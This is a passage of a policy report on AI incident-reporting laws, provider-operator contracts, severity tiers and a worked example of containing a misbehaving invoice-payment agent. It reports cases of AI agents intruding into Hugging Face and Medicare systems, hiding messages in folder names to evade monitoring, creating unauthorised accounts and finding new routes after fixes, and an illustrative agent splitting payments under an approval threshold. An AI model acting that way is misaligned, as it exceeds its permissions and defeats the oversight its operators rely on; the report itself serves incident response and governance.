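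The Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Every row in the table is law except the Code of Practice.

| Rule and duty-holder | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
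|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5): deployer of a high-risk system | Reason to think that use as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | When the deployer has that reason | Without undue delay; the deployer must also suspend use | Provider or distributor, and the national authority | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26(5): same deployer | Serious incident | When the deployer identifies it | Immediately | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authority | Same dates |
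| AI Act, Article 73: provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Awareness of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority of the country where it happened | No practical effect before the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55: provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Not stated | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | In force |
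| Code of Practice: providers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness that the provider's model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office | Voluntary, in use |
| California SB 53: developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services | In force |
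| California SB 53: same developer | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovery | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | In force |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315: frontier developers | Much the same as California's | Varies with the wording | 72 hours | The state | Start at the beginning of 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 33: organisation that decides how personal data is used | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Awareness | 72 hours, where feasible | Data protection authority | In force |
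| NIS2, Article 23: important companies in listed sectors, such as energy and transport | Significant incident | Awareness | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice; final report a month after that | National response team or authority | In force through national laws |
| DORA, Article 19: EU financial companies | Major computer incident | Classification as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness; if classified later than that, 4 hours from classification | Financial regulator | In force |
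| US securities rules: listed companies | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | The company's decision that it is material | 4 business days | Public filing | In force |

The invoice company's duplicate payment of $48,000 probably triggers none of these rules. Paying invoices isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the company doesn't develop a model, and nobody leaked personal data. If the agent had instead emailed a list of self-employed suppliers and their bank details to a stranger, the GDPR would probably apply, and its clock runs through weekends. If a clerk noticed that leak at 14:00 on Wednesday, the notice would be due at 14:00 on Saturday. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the 72 hours to 96, so a company should check the current figure.)

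The American rule gives listed companies more time. According to the broadcaster CNA, a company has four business days to file after deciding that the incident is material to investors. If directors decide this on a Thursday, the filing is due the following Wednesday. The rules require companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but what counts as unreasonable is open to dispute.

DORA only partly avoids this problem. A bank must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. But if the bank classifies the incident as major after those 24 hours, it still has four hours from the classification, so a bank that takes two days to classify an incident can still report on time.

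The starting point for New York's 72-hour deadline changed during the legislative process. Under the bill lawmakers passed in 2025, the period started when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts that gave it reason to believe one had occurred. When the governor signed the bill that December, her office said the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Counting from the earlier event is safer for developers.

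### What the EU postponed

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Many older guides still give August 2026, including the European Commission's page on its draft guidance for Article 73.

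Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it covers little until the rules that define those systems take effect. The Act's clearest duty to stop using a system, in Article 26(5), does not apply yet either.

The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports.

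The extra time could be useful, because the draft guidance for Article 73 has a gap that matters for agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft for assuming that one system causes one incident. For example, a supplier's agent and a buyer's agent could keep adjusting prices in response to each other until a hospital can't afford a medicine. Each agent may have behaved normally on its own, so each provider could conclude that its system caused nothing reportable.

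### Why California did not require a report on Hugging Face

California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief published on 18 September 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research group.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
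- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

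Nobody died or was injured in the July intrusion, and nobody has claimed a loss near $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground. OpenAI's agents hid messages in folder names and created accounts OpenAI hadn't authorised, which could count as deceiving the developer to get around its controls. But the state would also have to show that this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, though not hacking of OpenAI itself, so lawyers could argue over whether the exception applies. The officials' conclusion is reasonable given the law's narrow wording.

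Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that no agent escape so far has clearly met this bar, and that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Those states' shorter deadline of 72 hours would therefore have made no difference to Hugging Face, because it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

Under a wider definition, SB 53 could have required OpenAI to report the Medicare case within 15 days. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, so the deadline would have fallen around the end of the month, before OpenAI wrote to Australia on 10 September. But the report would have gone to California's emergency office, and SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

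*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that governments can make better policy later. The law's fifteen-day deadline is sensible for that purpose, since a report written on the first day would contain little anyone could learn from, but it is far too long for someone whose systems an agent may still be using.

### Why the European answer is disputed

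OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to this article for the claim that the Act's definition arguably wouldn't cover the intrusion, but Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it was reportable.

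One doubt is whether the intrusion caused a kind of harm the Act covers. It didn't kill anyone or shut down a power station. Breaking into a company's servers and taking its data might count as serious harm to property, but the Act doesn't make clear whether property includes data. This question doesn't arise under the Code of Practice, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its first report under the Code would have been due on 25 July.

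But a voluntary code can't widen the Act's definition. The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could dispute the duty in court.

It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers models that a company hasn't released. The lawyer Zhang Ying explains in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026) that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the duty doesn't apply to a model that a laboratory is only testing.

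The Commission disagrees. Punto Informatico quoted one of its officials as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said much the same in The New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, take the opposite view and want the gap closed.

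The Commission's reading serves the law's purpose but fits its wording poorly, because a model that escapes from a laboratory affects the market without anyone having supplied it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a stronger argument, since they treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. If a test version shares that run with a product already on sale, the provider has placed "the model" on the market, and the provider's duties cover the test version too.

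If a court accepts this argument, the reporting duty would cover many experiments, but not those on a model from an entirely new training run. A duty that depends on whether a model was developed from an earlier one is a poor safeguard, because an entirely new model may be the laboratory's most capable and the one whose behaviour it knows least about.

The AI Office may settle some of this. It decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Office has so far only asked for information, and has not found a violation or imposed a penalty. OpenAI's decision to notify the EU therefore doesn't prove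 that it was required to.

### What GovAI would change

Two of GovAI's seven recommendations address the gaps above. One would make reporting mandatory for near misses, so the duty to report would no longer depend on someone getting hurt. The other would extend mandatory reporting to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would settle the dispute over unreleased models.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion did not cover the 27 June decision to let the run continue. An investigator with legal powers could have asked the on-call staff why they made that decision.

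Such an investigator needs records, so GovAI proposes specifying what data developers must preserve. It also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent is responsible, which would have helped Hugging Face during the days when it didn't know whom to call. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

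The main practical objection to requiring reports of near misses is the volume. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three intrusions, according to Hardwareluxx. Including near misses could produce many more reports than that review did, and the AI Office has around 125 staff in total, according to The New Indian Express. Regulators would need a short standard form for minor events and a clear test for which events warrant investigation, or serious reports could be overlooked.

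GovAI also suggests trying safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. This should encourage companies to report events that no outsider would discover. But a company could report a foreseeable failure quickly to escape punishment for it. Limiting the protection to what the report reveals, and leaving victims free to claim compensation, would reduce that risk.

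### Whom the White House demand binds

On 9 October 2026 the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials President Trump put in charge of advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this "not optional". The full statement appears in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

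The demand appears to have no legal force. The statement doesn't cite a statute, name a penalty, define an incident, or set a deadline in hours. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, apparently the White House accord of September, which is voluntary. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

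The officials warned all companies against "delayed notification" but did not specify how long a delay they would accept. Anthropic discovered the incidents behind the statement in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, at least eight days later.

A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand. Andrew Ferguson, one of the group's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as CNA's example of a company concealing known security weaknesses. A laboratory that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one might face such a case, though under consumer protection law rather than the October statement.

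The statement has one advantage over most of the laws in the table. The officials told Anthropic they expected immediate transparency to "the entities involved" as well as to the government. If OpenAI had followed the same instruction in August, Australia would have heard about the Medicare intrusion weeks earlier.

The demand may become more concrete. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. One of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches and other problems. But Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

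### Where the law requires someone to stop an agent

Article 26(5) of the AI Act comes closest to a containment deadline. If a deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system according to its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay.

Suppose a recruitment company uses an agent to reject weak applicants, and a manager notices that it rejects almost everyone over 50. From December 2027, the company would have to suspend the agent. Even then, the duty would not apply to a payment agent that loses a company's money, because that loss is not a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights.

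"Suspend use" also doesn't specify how much the company must stop. Someone could close the agent's web page while its queued rejection emails still go out. To comply in substance, a company should also pause the queue and revoke the agent's access.

After reporting a serious incident, providers of high-risk systems will have to investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Article 73 also forbids them to alter the system during the investigation in a way that could affect a later study of the causes, unless they tell the authorities first. Suspending a key or taking a system offline shouldn't conflict with this rule, but retraining the model might, so a provider should keep a copy of the faulty version.

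For general-purpose models, the reporting duty in Article 55 covers "possible corrective measures" but sets no deadline for carrying them out. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but this power is better suited to a model that stays dangerous for weeks than to an agent that is sending payments now. SB 53's reporting rules don't require a developer to stop anything.

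General security laws require companies to be able to handle incidents. A bank that let an agent leak customer data for a week after discovering the leak would probably breach its security duties as well as its reporting deadline. But these laws set no deadline for stopping the leak, and a regulator would judge afterwards whether the bank's measures had been adequate.

### What a contract has to add

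Participants in NIST's May workshop asked for contract terms on incidents, but the workshop report, IR 8621, only records the discussion and doesn't require anyone to adopt such terms.

A few laws require suppliers to help their customers with incidents. DORA requires a financial company's contracts with technology suppliers to provide for help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. The GDPR requires a supplier that handles personal data for a customer to tell the customer about a breach without undue delay and to help it meet its own duties afterward. Most operators have to ask their suppliers for anything else.

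Standard API terms for AI models commonly let the provider suspend an account it considers a security risk, and exclude liability for the customer's resulting losses. Providers much less commonly promise to suspend an account within a stated time at the customer's request. An operator should check the terms it has accepted, because terms change often and a reseller's may differ from the provider's.

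The terms below are illustrations of what the invoice company could ask for.

| Clause | Illustrative term | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A phone number that a person able to restrict the account answers at any hour, tested every three months | An urgent report waits in an inbox |
| Notice by the provider | Within 24 hours of suspecting that its model or systems affected the operator | The provider investigates for weeks before telling anyone |
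| Notice by the operator | Within 24 hours of suspecting a fault in the model | Other operators stay exposed |
| Logs | Preserve within one hour of a request; deliver within 24 hours | Records expire during negotiations |
| Authority to suspend | Named people on each side may order it, and the provider acts within 15 minutes | Staff look for someone to approve it |
| Wrong suspension | No liability for acting in good faith; service restored within one hour of the all-clear | The provider hesitates, or restores service slowly |

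Notice periods matter partly because a legal deadline can start before the provider knows about an incident. Under Article 73, the 15 days start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Suppose the recruitment company identifies a serious incident on 1 March 2028 and tells its provider on 11 March. If the 15 days started when the company became aware, the provider has only five days left to report, until 16 March. With a two-day deadline, the report would already be eight days late when the company told the provider.

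The contact clause also matters legally, because Article 26(5) applies the provider's reporting rules to a deployer that can't reach the provider of a high-risk system after a serious incident. A small recruitment company may therefore have to report on a model it knows little about.

Many commercial contracts have confidentiality clauses that forbid each side to disclose what it learns about the other. A cautious lawyer might read such a clause as forbidding the invoice company to tell a supplier that a particular model paid the wrong account. The contract should exempt incident notices to affected parties, authorities and other operators at risk. It should also say that sending a notice does not admit fault. The Commission takes the same approach in its reporting template for general-purpose models, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

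The log clause has to specify which records it covers. For the invoice agent, these would be prompts, outputs, tool requests, the model version and the times when the provider changed any filter. The provider will need to remove other customers' data before it delivers anything, so the deadline for preserving the logs should be much shorter than the deadline for delivering them.

### Who pays for a wrong suspension

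Suppose there is a 5% chance that a report about the invoice agent is correct. If it is, suspending the account would prevent a loss of $48,000. If it isn't, the suspension would cost the company $2,000 in delayed work. On average, suspending saves $2,400 (0.05 × $48,000) and costs $1,900 (0.95 × $2,000), so the two companies together are better off suspending.

If the contract makes the provider pay for wrong suspensions but not for fraud it failed to stop, the provider bears the $1,900 and gets none of the $2,400, so it has a financial reason to wait for more evidence. If the provider pays for neither, it has little financial reason to avoid careless suspensions or to restore service quickly after one.

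A workable compromise divides the cost of a suspension according to who initiated it. When an authorised person at the operator requests the suspension, the operator should bear the cost, because it knows its own business best. When the provider acts on its own suspicion, it should not be liable if it recorded its reason at the time, told the operator promptly and restored service within the agreed period. The provider should pay for losses after that period, and for losses from a suspension requested by an impostor whose identity it failed to check.

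When a provider misses a deadline, many service contracts offer the customer only a credit against the next bill. If the invoice company spends $1,000 a month on the model, a 10% credit is worth $100, which won't persuade a provider to staff a phone line at night. A right to leave the contract without penalty after two missed deadlines would put more pressure on the provider, though a large provider may not mind losing a small customer.

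Small operators often can't negotiate. The invoice company could still buy a support plan with an emergency line, or use the model through a reseller that accepts these terms. According to Help Net Security, Article 89(2) of the AI Act lets the company complain to the Commission if it builds its own agent on the provider's model and suspects that the provider has broken its duties.

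## How do both sides' duties fit together in one incident?

No published standard pairs an operator's deadlines with a provider's for each severity tier, so the table below only illustrates how the two could fit together. Numbers marked S come from a published source, and those marked I are illustrative. The operator's deadlines run from the alert or page, and the provider's run from when a report reaches the agreed channel.

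| | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The agent may still be acting and nobody could undo its next action, or several operators have the same fault | The agent may still be acting outside its task, but someone could undo its next action | The agent behaved oddly but can do little harm | Someone set a control up wrongly, with no effect so far |
| Operator answers within | 5 minutes (S) | 15 minutes (S) | Next business day (S) | 1 week (S) |
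| Operator's first containment step | Software removes the dangerous permission and pauses the agent within 1 minute (I) | Software disables the tool involved within 1 minute (I) | A person must approve the actions concerned | Correct the control while the agent keeps running |
| Evidence for declaring a stop | The full checklist, plus answers from the provider and affected parties | The full checklist | The full checklist, if anyone stops the agent | None, because nothing has to stop |
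| Provider answers within | 15 minutes (I) | 1 hour (I) | 1 business day (I) | 1 week (I) |
| Provider takes a first step to reduce harm within | 1 hour (I) | 4 hours (I) | 5 business days (I) | No limit |
| Who may restart the agent | A named executive at the operator, after the provider lifts any restriction of its own | The manager responsible for the process | The agent's owner | No restart needed |

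The sourced numbers were set for other purposes. The five minutes and the next business day come from Adventure Works, the fictional retailer that grades outages. GitLab gives its specialists 15 minutes to answer a critical page, and Microsoft allows a week for a badly configured rule in its agent template.

Software takes the first step in the two highest tiers because people hesitate. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. He was discussing attackers who use AI agents, but an engineer deciding at night whether to stop her own company's agent could easily hesitate as long.

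### One night with the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice company requires a person to approve any payment over $10,000, and its bank holds payments to new suppliers for four hours. The times and sums in this example are illustrative.

| Time | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent adds a supplier called Halden Freight and requests five payments of $9,600 to it | Nobody |
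| 02:01 | A monitor notices. Software sets the tier to High because the bank will hold the money until 06:00, makes the harness refuse further payments, and pages the engineer on call | A written rule |
| 02:09 | The engineer answers and takes charge | Engineer |
| 02:12 | She finds no purchase order for Halden Freight. She pauses the session, freezes its queue and blocks renewal of its bank token | Engineer |
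| 02:18 | She copies the session's records and kills it, with automatic restart off | Engineer |
| 02:20 | She pages the provider | Engineer |
| 02:24 | The finance manager asks the bank to cancel the five payments | Finance manager |
| 02:31 | The provider's responder answers and checks the engineer's identity | Provider's responder |
| 02:35 | The provider suspends the agent's API key | Provider's responder, at the engineer's request |
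| 02:50 | A building firm reports that its agent, on the same model version, has also split payments to an unknown supplier. Its bank pays instantly | Building firm |
| 02:55 | The provider raises the tier to Critical | Provider's incident lead |
| 03:10 | The provider starts moving all customers to the previous model version and warns other operators | Provider's incident lead |
| 03:40 | Test requests to the faulty version fail on every service the provider runs | Provider's incident lead |
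| 04:15 | The invoice company declares a confirmed stop | Engineer |

The engineer's message to the provider at 02:20 might read:

> Our invoice agent, session 33, added a supplier with no purchase order at 02:00 and requested five payments of $9,600. We have killed the session, but one sub-agent may still be running. Please suspend the key ending 4C2 now. Nothing else uses it. Please also preserve all records for this account since noon on Friday. I am in charge until 06:00 and you can reach me on this number.

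It names the person in charge and gives the time her shift ends, so the provider won't try to reach her after she has gone off duty. Because the key is separate, the provider can suspend it without stopping the company's customer-service assistant.

The invoice company's agent had already stopped paying when the tier rose, so the change mostly affected the provider. Two companies with different harnesses and instructions had seen the same odd behaviour on one model version, which pointed to the model. The building firm's bank also paid at once, so nobody could undo the next payment. The provider's message at 02:55 might read:

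> A second customer has reported the same behaviour on your model version, so this incident is now Critical. We do not know the cause. We will start moving all customers to the previous version at 03:10. Until then, remove payment permissions from any agent on the current version. We will send another update by 03:40.

A rising tier could cause a dispute about the provider's deadline. If the provider simply got a fresh hour whenever the tier rose, a rise at 06:00 would extend its original deadline of 06:20 to 07:00. The companies can prevent this by agreeing in advance that

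new deadline = the earlier of r + M₁ and u + M₂

where r is when the report arrived, M₁ is the limit for the old tier, u is when the tier rose and M₂ is the limit for the new tier. Here the report arrived at 02:20 with a four-hour limit, and the tier rose at 02:55 to one with a one-hour limit. The new deadline is the earlier of 06:20 and 03:55. The provider began moving customers to the previous version at 03:10, so it took its first step with 45 minutes to spare.

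The engineer couldn't declare a confirmed stop as soon as she killed the session. With the token lifetime and delays from the earlier example, the agent's last possible payment was 21 minutes after she blocked renewal, at 02:33, and the bank's logs were complete up to that point at 02:48. She spent most of the remaining time accounting for the sub-agent and looking for anything the agent had left behind. Her note to the morning shift might read:

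> The agent was confirmed stopped at 04:15. The bank has cancelled all five payments. Forty other invoices are waiting, and a person must release each one. The agent must stay off because the provider has not found the cause.

### If the operator does not answer

If the engineer's phone is off, the paging software tries a second person at 02:16 and a third at 02:31. The payment tool stays disabled throughout, and the software should also pause the session if nobody has answered by 02:16.

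The provider may also need the operator's help. After the building firm's report, the provider might find the invoice agent's requests in its own records and phone the operator, but get no answer. In a Critical incident, a sensible default is for the provider to suspend that agent's key if the operator hasn't responded within 15 minutes, leave a message and keep phoning. The operator has to agree to this in its contract beforehand.

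Halden Freight could turn out to be a real haulage company that the finance manager approved by email on Friday and that billed five deliveries separately. In that case, the suspension has needlessly halted 40 legitimate payments, and it may last all weekend because nobody is there to lift it.

By the same comparison of costs as in the contract example, suspending is worth the risk when

p > C / (C + L)

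where p is the chance that the alarm is real, C is the cost of a wrong suspension and L is the loss that a correct one prevents. With that example's figures, $48,000 for L and $2,000 for C, the provider should act when p exceeds 4%. If the suspension lasts all weekend and costs $12,000, the threshold is 20%. If the agent also pays wages and a stop would cost $40,000, the threshold is 45%, which a provider may not reach without help from the operator.

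The operator knows C and the provider usually doesn't, so the operator should tell the provider in advance which keys to suspend if the operator doesn't respond. Saul recommends preparing a similar decision tree that covers what the company can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing.

### If the provider does not answer

At the High tier, the provider has until 03:20 to answer the engineer's page. She shouldn't wait for a reply before protecting her own company. She can usually delete the agent's API key herself in the company's account settings.

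If nobody has answered by 03:20, the engineer should treat the model version as unsafe by default. She blocks every other agent that runs on it from taking permanent actions, and finance staff pay urgent invoices by hand. She also calls the provider's second contact. She shouldn't switch the work to a backup agent that uses the same model.

If the cause was a mistake in the company's own instructions, this default would needlessly restrict a second system. The invoice agent would stay off, and the customer-service assistant would also be unable to issue refunds until Monday.

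The default also doesn't help the building firm. The invoice company doesn't know that the firm has the same fault, and only the provider has heard from both. No rule the operator adopts can make up for that, which is the best argument for insisting that the provider have someone answering the phone at night.

### If the two disagree about suspending

When the operator asks for its own agent to be suspended, the provider should comply, even if it thinks the fault lies in the operator's instructions. The suspension delays only the operator's work, and the provider can restore the agent's key in a minute.

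A harder disagreement arises when the provider wants to suspend the agent's activity and the operator insists that the payments are legitimate. By default, the company asking for the stop should prevail, but only for four hours (I), and the stop should cover no more than is needed to prevent the harm. During that time, a senior person at each company reviews the evidence. The suspension then ends unless the provider can give a new reason or the agent could still harm outsiders. It can safely expire because people at both companies are watching, unlike an automatic pause that nobody has answered. Both companies must agree to restart before the four hours are up.

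If the provider is wrong, 40 legitimate payments are late. A clerk who takes five minutes to check and release each one by hand would clear them in three hours and 20 minutes, so the harm is mostly the clerk's lost time. For an agent that makes 4,000 payments a night, the same rule would be far more disruptive, and the operator might reasonably demand stronger evidence before a suspension.

A fair objection is that this gives the provider power over a customer's business on thin evidence. The time limit is the main protection. The provider should also have to record its reason when it acts, so the operator can contest the decision later.

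The two companies have to agree on such rules before an incident. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 people played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds for escalation, the participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. An operator arguing with its provider at 03:00 is in much the same position, but it also has the bank's record of what the agent did, which the provider doesn't control.

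### What has to happen before a restart

Key Practice 7, the recovery step in the NIST, NSA and CISA guidance, covers what to check before restarting an agent. The agencies don't divide the work between operator and provider, so the division below assumes an agent built on a provider's API.

| Step | Operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from a verified baseline | Harness code, container images, tool settings and memory | Model weights and the software that serves them |
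| Test the controls | Monitors, logs, network allowlist, permissions and the kill command | Classifiers and key suspension |
| Replay the incident | Send the recorded tool calls through the new controls | Send the recorded prompts to the corrected model |
| Accept the remaining risk | A named executive, for the agent | A named manager, for lifting any restriction on the model |

A verified baseline is a copy that the company has reason to believe nobody has tampered with. It must date from before the cause of the incident, which may be much earlier than the first alert. If someone planted a bad instruction in the agent's memory three weeks ago, restoring last night's backup will also bring back the instruction. The agencies also want organisations to fix or report any weakness the agent exploited, according to National Law Review.

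The kill command needs a real test, because an engineer's change during the incident may have broken it. The company can start a harmless session, kill it and check that it ended.

The engineer can replay the incident by sending the five recorded payment requests through the new controls to see whether they would have been caught. If the controls follow fixed rules, the result will be the same every time. She should then vary the test, for example with six payments of $8,000 spread over two days, because a rule written for five payments in a minute might miss them. In TechRadar, a Mitiga executive advises deployers to do this kind of replay and review every access grant before re-enabling an agent, and to treat a vendor's statement that it has fixed the model as only a first step.

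Testing the model itself is harder. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, ExecutiveGov reports, so one clean run means little. After n clean runs, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 300 clean runs, the agent's failure rate could still be about 1%. If the company processes 1,000 invoices a day, the agent could still go wrong ten times a day. The operator therefore has to rely mainly on its own controls, however well the corrected model performs.

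A replay also tests only the route the agent took last time. OpenAI's repairs in early July would probably have passed a replay because they blocked the agents' old route, but the agents soon found a new one. The invoice company can allow for this by restarting in stages. In the first week, a person could approve every payment. After that, the bank could enforce a daily limit of $5,000 until the company has more experience with the corrected agent.

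Providers have an additional problem if the incident happened during training. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a provider resumes training and penalises the model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to take the dangerous action in a way the monitor misses instead of learning to avoid it.

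The agencies say that an organisation should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA, and that it should document the decision and the risk it has accepted. "Senior leadership" is vague enough that everyone may assume someone else decided. One person should sign a statement such as this:

> I authorise the invoice agent to restart at 09:00 on Monday with a daily limit of $5,000, which the bank enforces. The provider has not explained why the model split the payments, and the model may do so again. If it does, we could lose $5,000 a day until someone notices. I accept this risk for 30 days and will then review it.

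An executive who doesn't want to sign this has learned something useful about whether the agent is ready.

### Finding out whether anyone can meet the clocks

The published AI incident exercises have mostly been tabletop discussions, which can reveal missing plans and contacts but can't show how long it takes to revoke a token. CISA held its first in June 2024, a four-hour simulated attack on an AI system with more than 50 experts, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that it helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact on the other side. Having those contacts can prevent delays like the Australian government's in September, when OpenAI wrote to a public inbox.

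In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the CISA exercise, Lucas argues that "information sharing" is too broad a goal and that participants should identify which facts each side lacks. In the invoice case, the operator doesn't know whether other customers have the same fault, and the provider doesn't know whether the bank has sent the money. A drill can test whether each side gets its missing fact in time to use it.

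*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which rogue AI agents carry out a massive cyberattack on the United States. Participants at first didn't know who was responsible, and they preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent. They also wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and said the country didn't have one. National security advisers need to know who attacked before they decide whether to retaliate, but the invoice company's engineer can disable a payment tool without knowing why the agent misused it. A company's plan should start with steps that make sense whatever the cause.

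To test whether it can meet the deadlines, a company has to actually carry out the steps. MeriTalk reports that Matthew Rogers, an industrial control systems expert at CISA, warned in September that short, isolated tests can make things seem to work when they wouldn't across a whole system. He suggests starting small, for example by checking whether staff can reach each other by backup methods during an outage.

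The invoice company could have a test agent request five $1 payments to the company's own account, at a weekend and without warning the engineer on call. Someone then records when each of these things happens:

1. the monitor raises an alert
2. the harness refuses a payment
3. a person answers the page
4. the session ends
5. the provider answers
6. a request using the suspended key fails

Everyone has to agree beforehand on what counts as success. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* notes that one team may count an alert as a success while another requires containment. In its example exercise, the security team detects stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. FedScoop recommends recording how long such decisions took, whether containment worked, how the response affected the service, and whether partners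 received evidence they could use.

Suppose that in a drill the provider answers after 11 minutes but can't suspend the key for another 50, because its list of authorised callers is out of date. It has met the 15-minute limit for answering a Critical page but missed the one-hour limit for reducing harm by a minute. If the two companies had recorded only the first response, they would have counted the drill as a success. Someone has to correct the list, and the companies should then repeat the drill to check the correction.

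A large provider can't hold a full exercise with every customer, so a small operator could ask to test the emergency line every three months by having the provider suspend a spare key that no agent uses. The test takes a few minutes and interrupts nothing.

A few good drills don't show that engineers will respond reliably. By the same formula as for clean runs, engineers who answer on time in all ten drills could still be missing 26% of real pages. They may also respond faster to a drill they expect than to a page on an ordinary Saturday night, so the company should include response times from real pages and false alarms in its figures.
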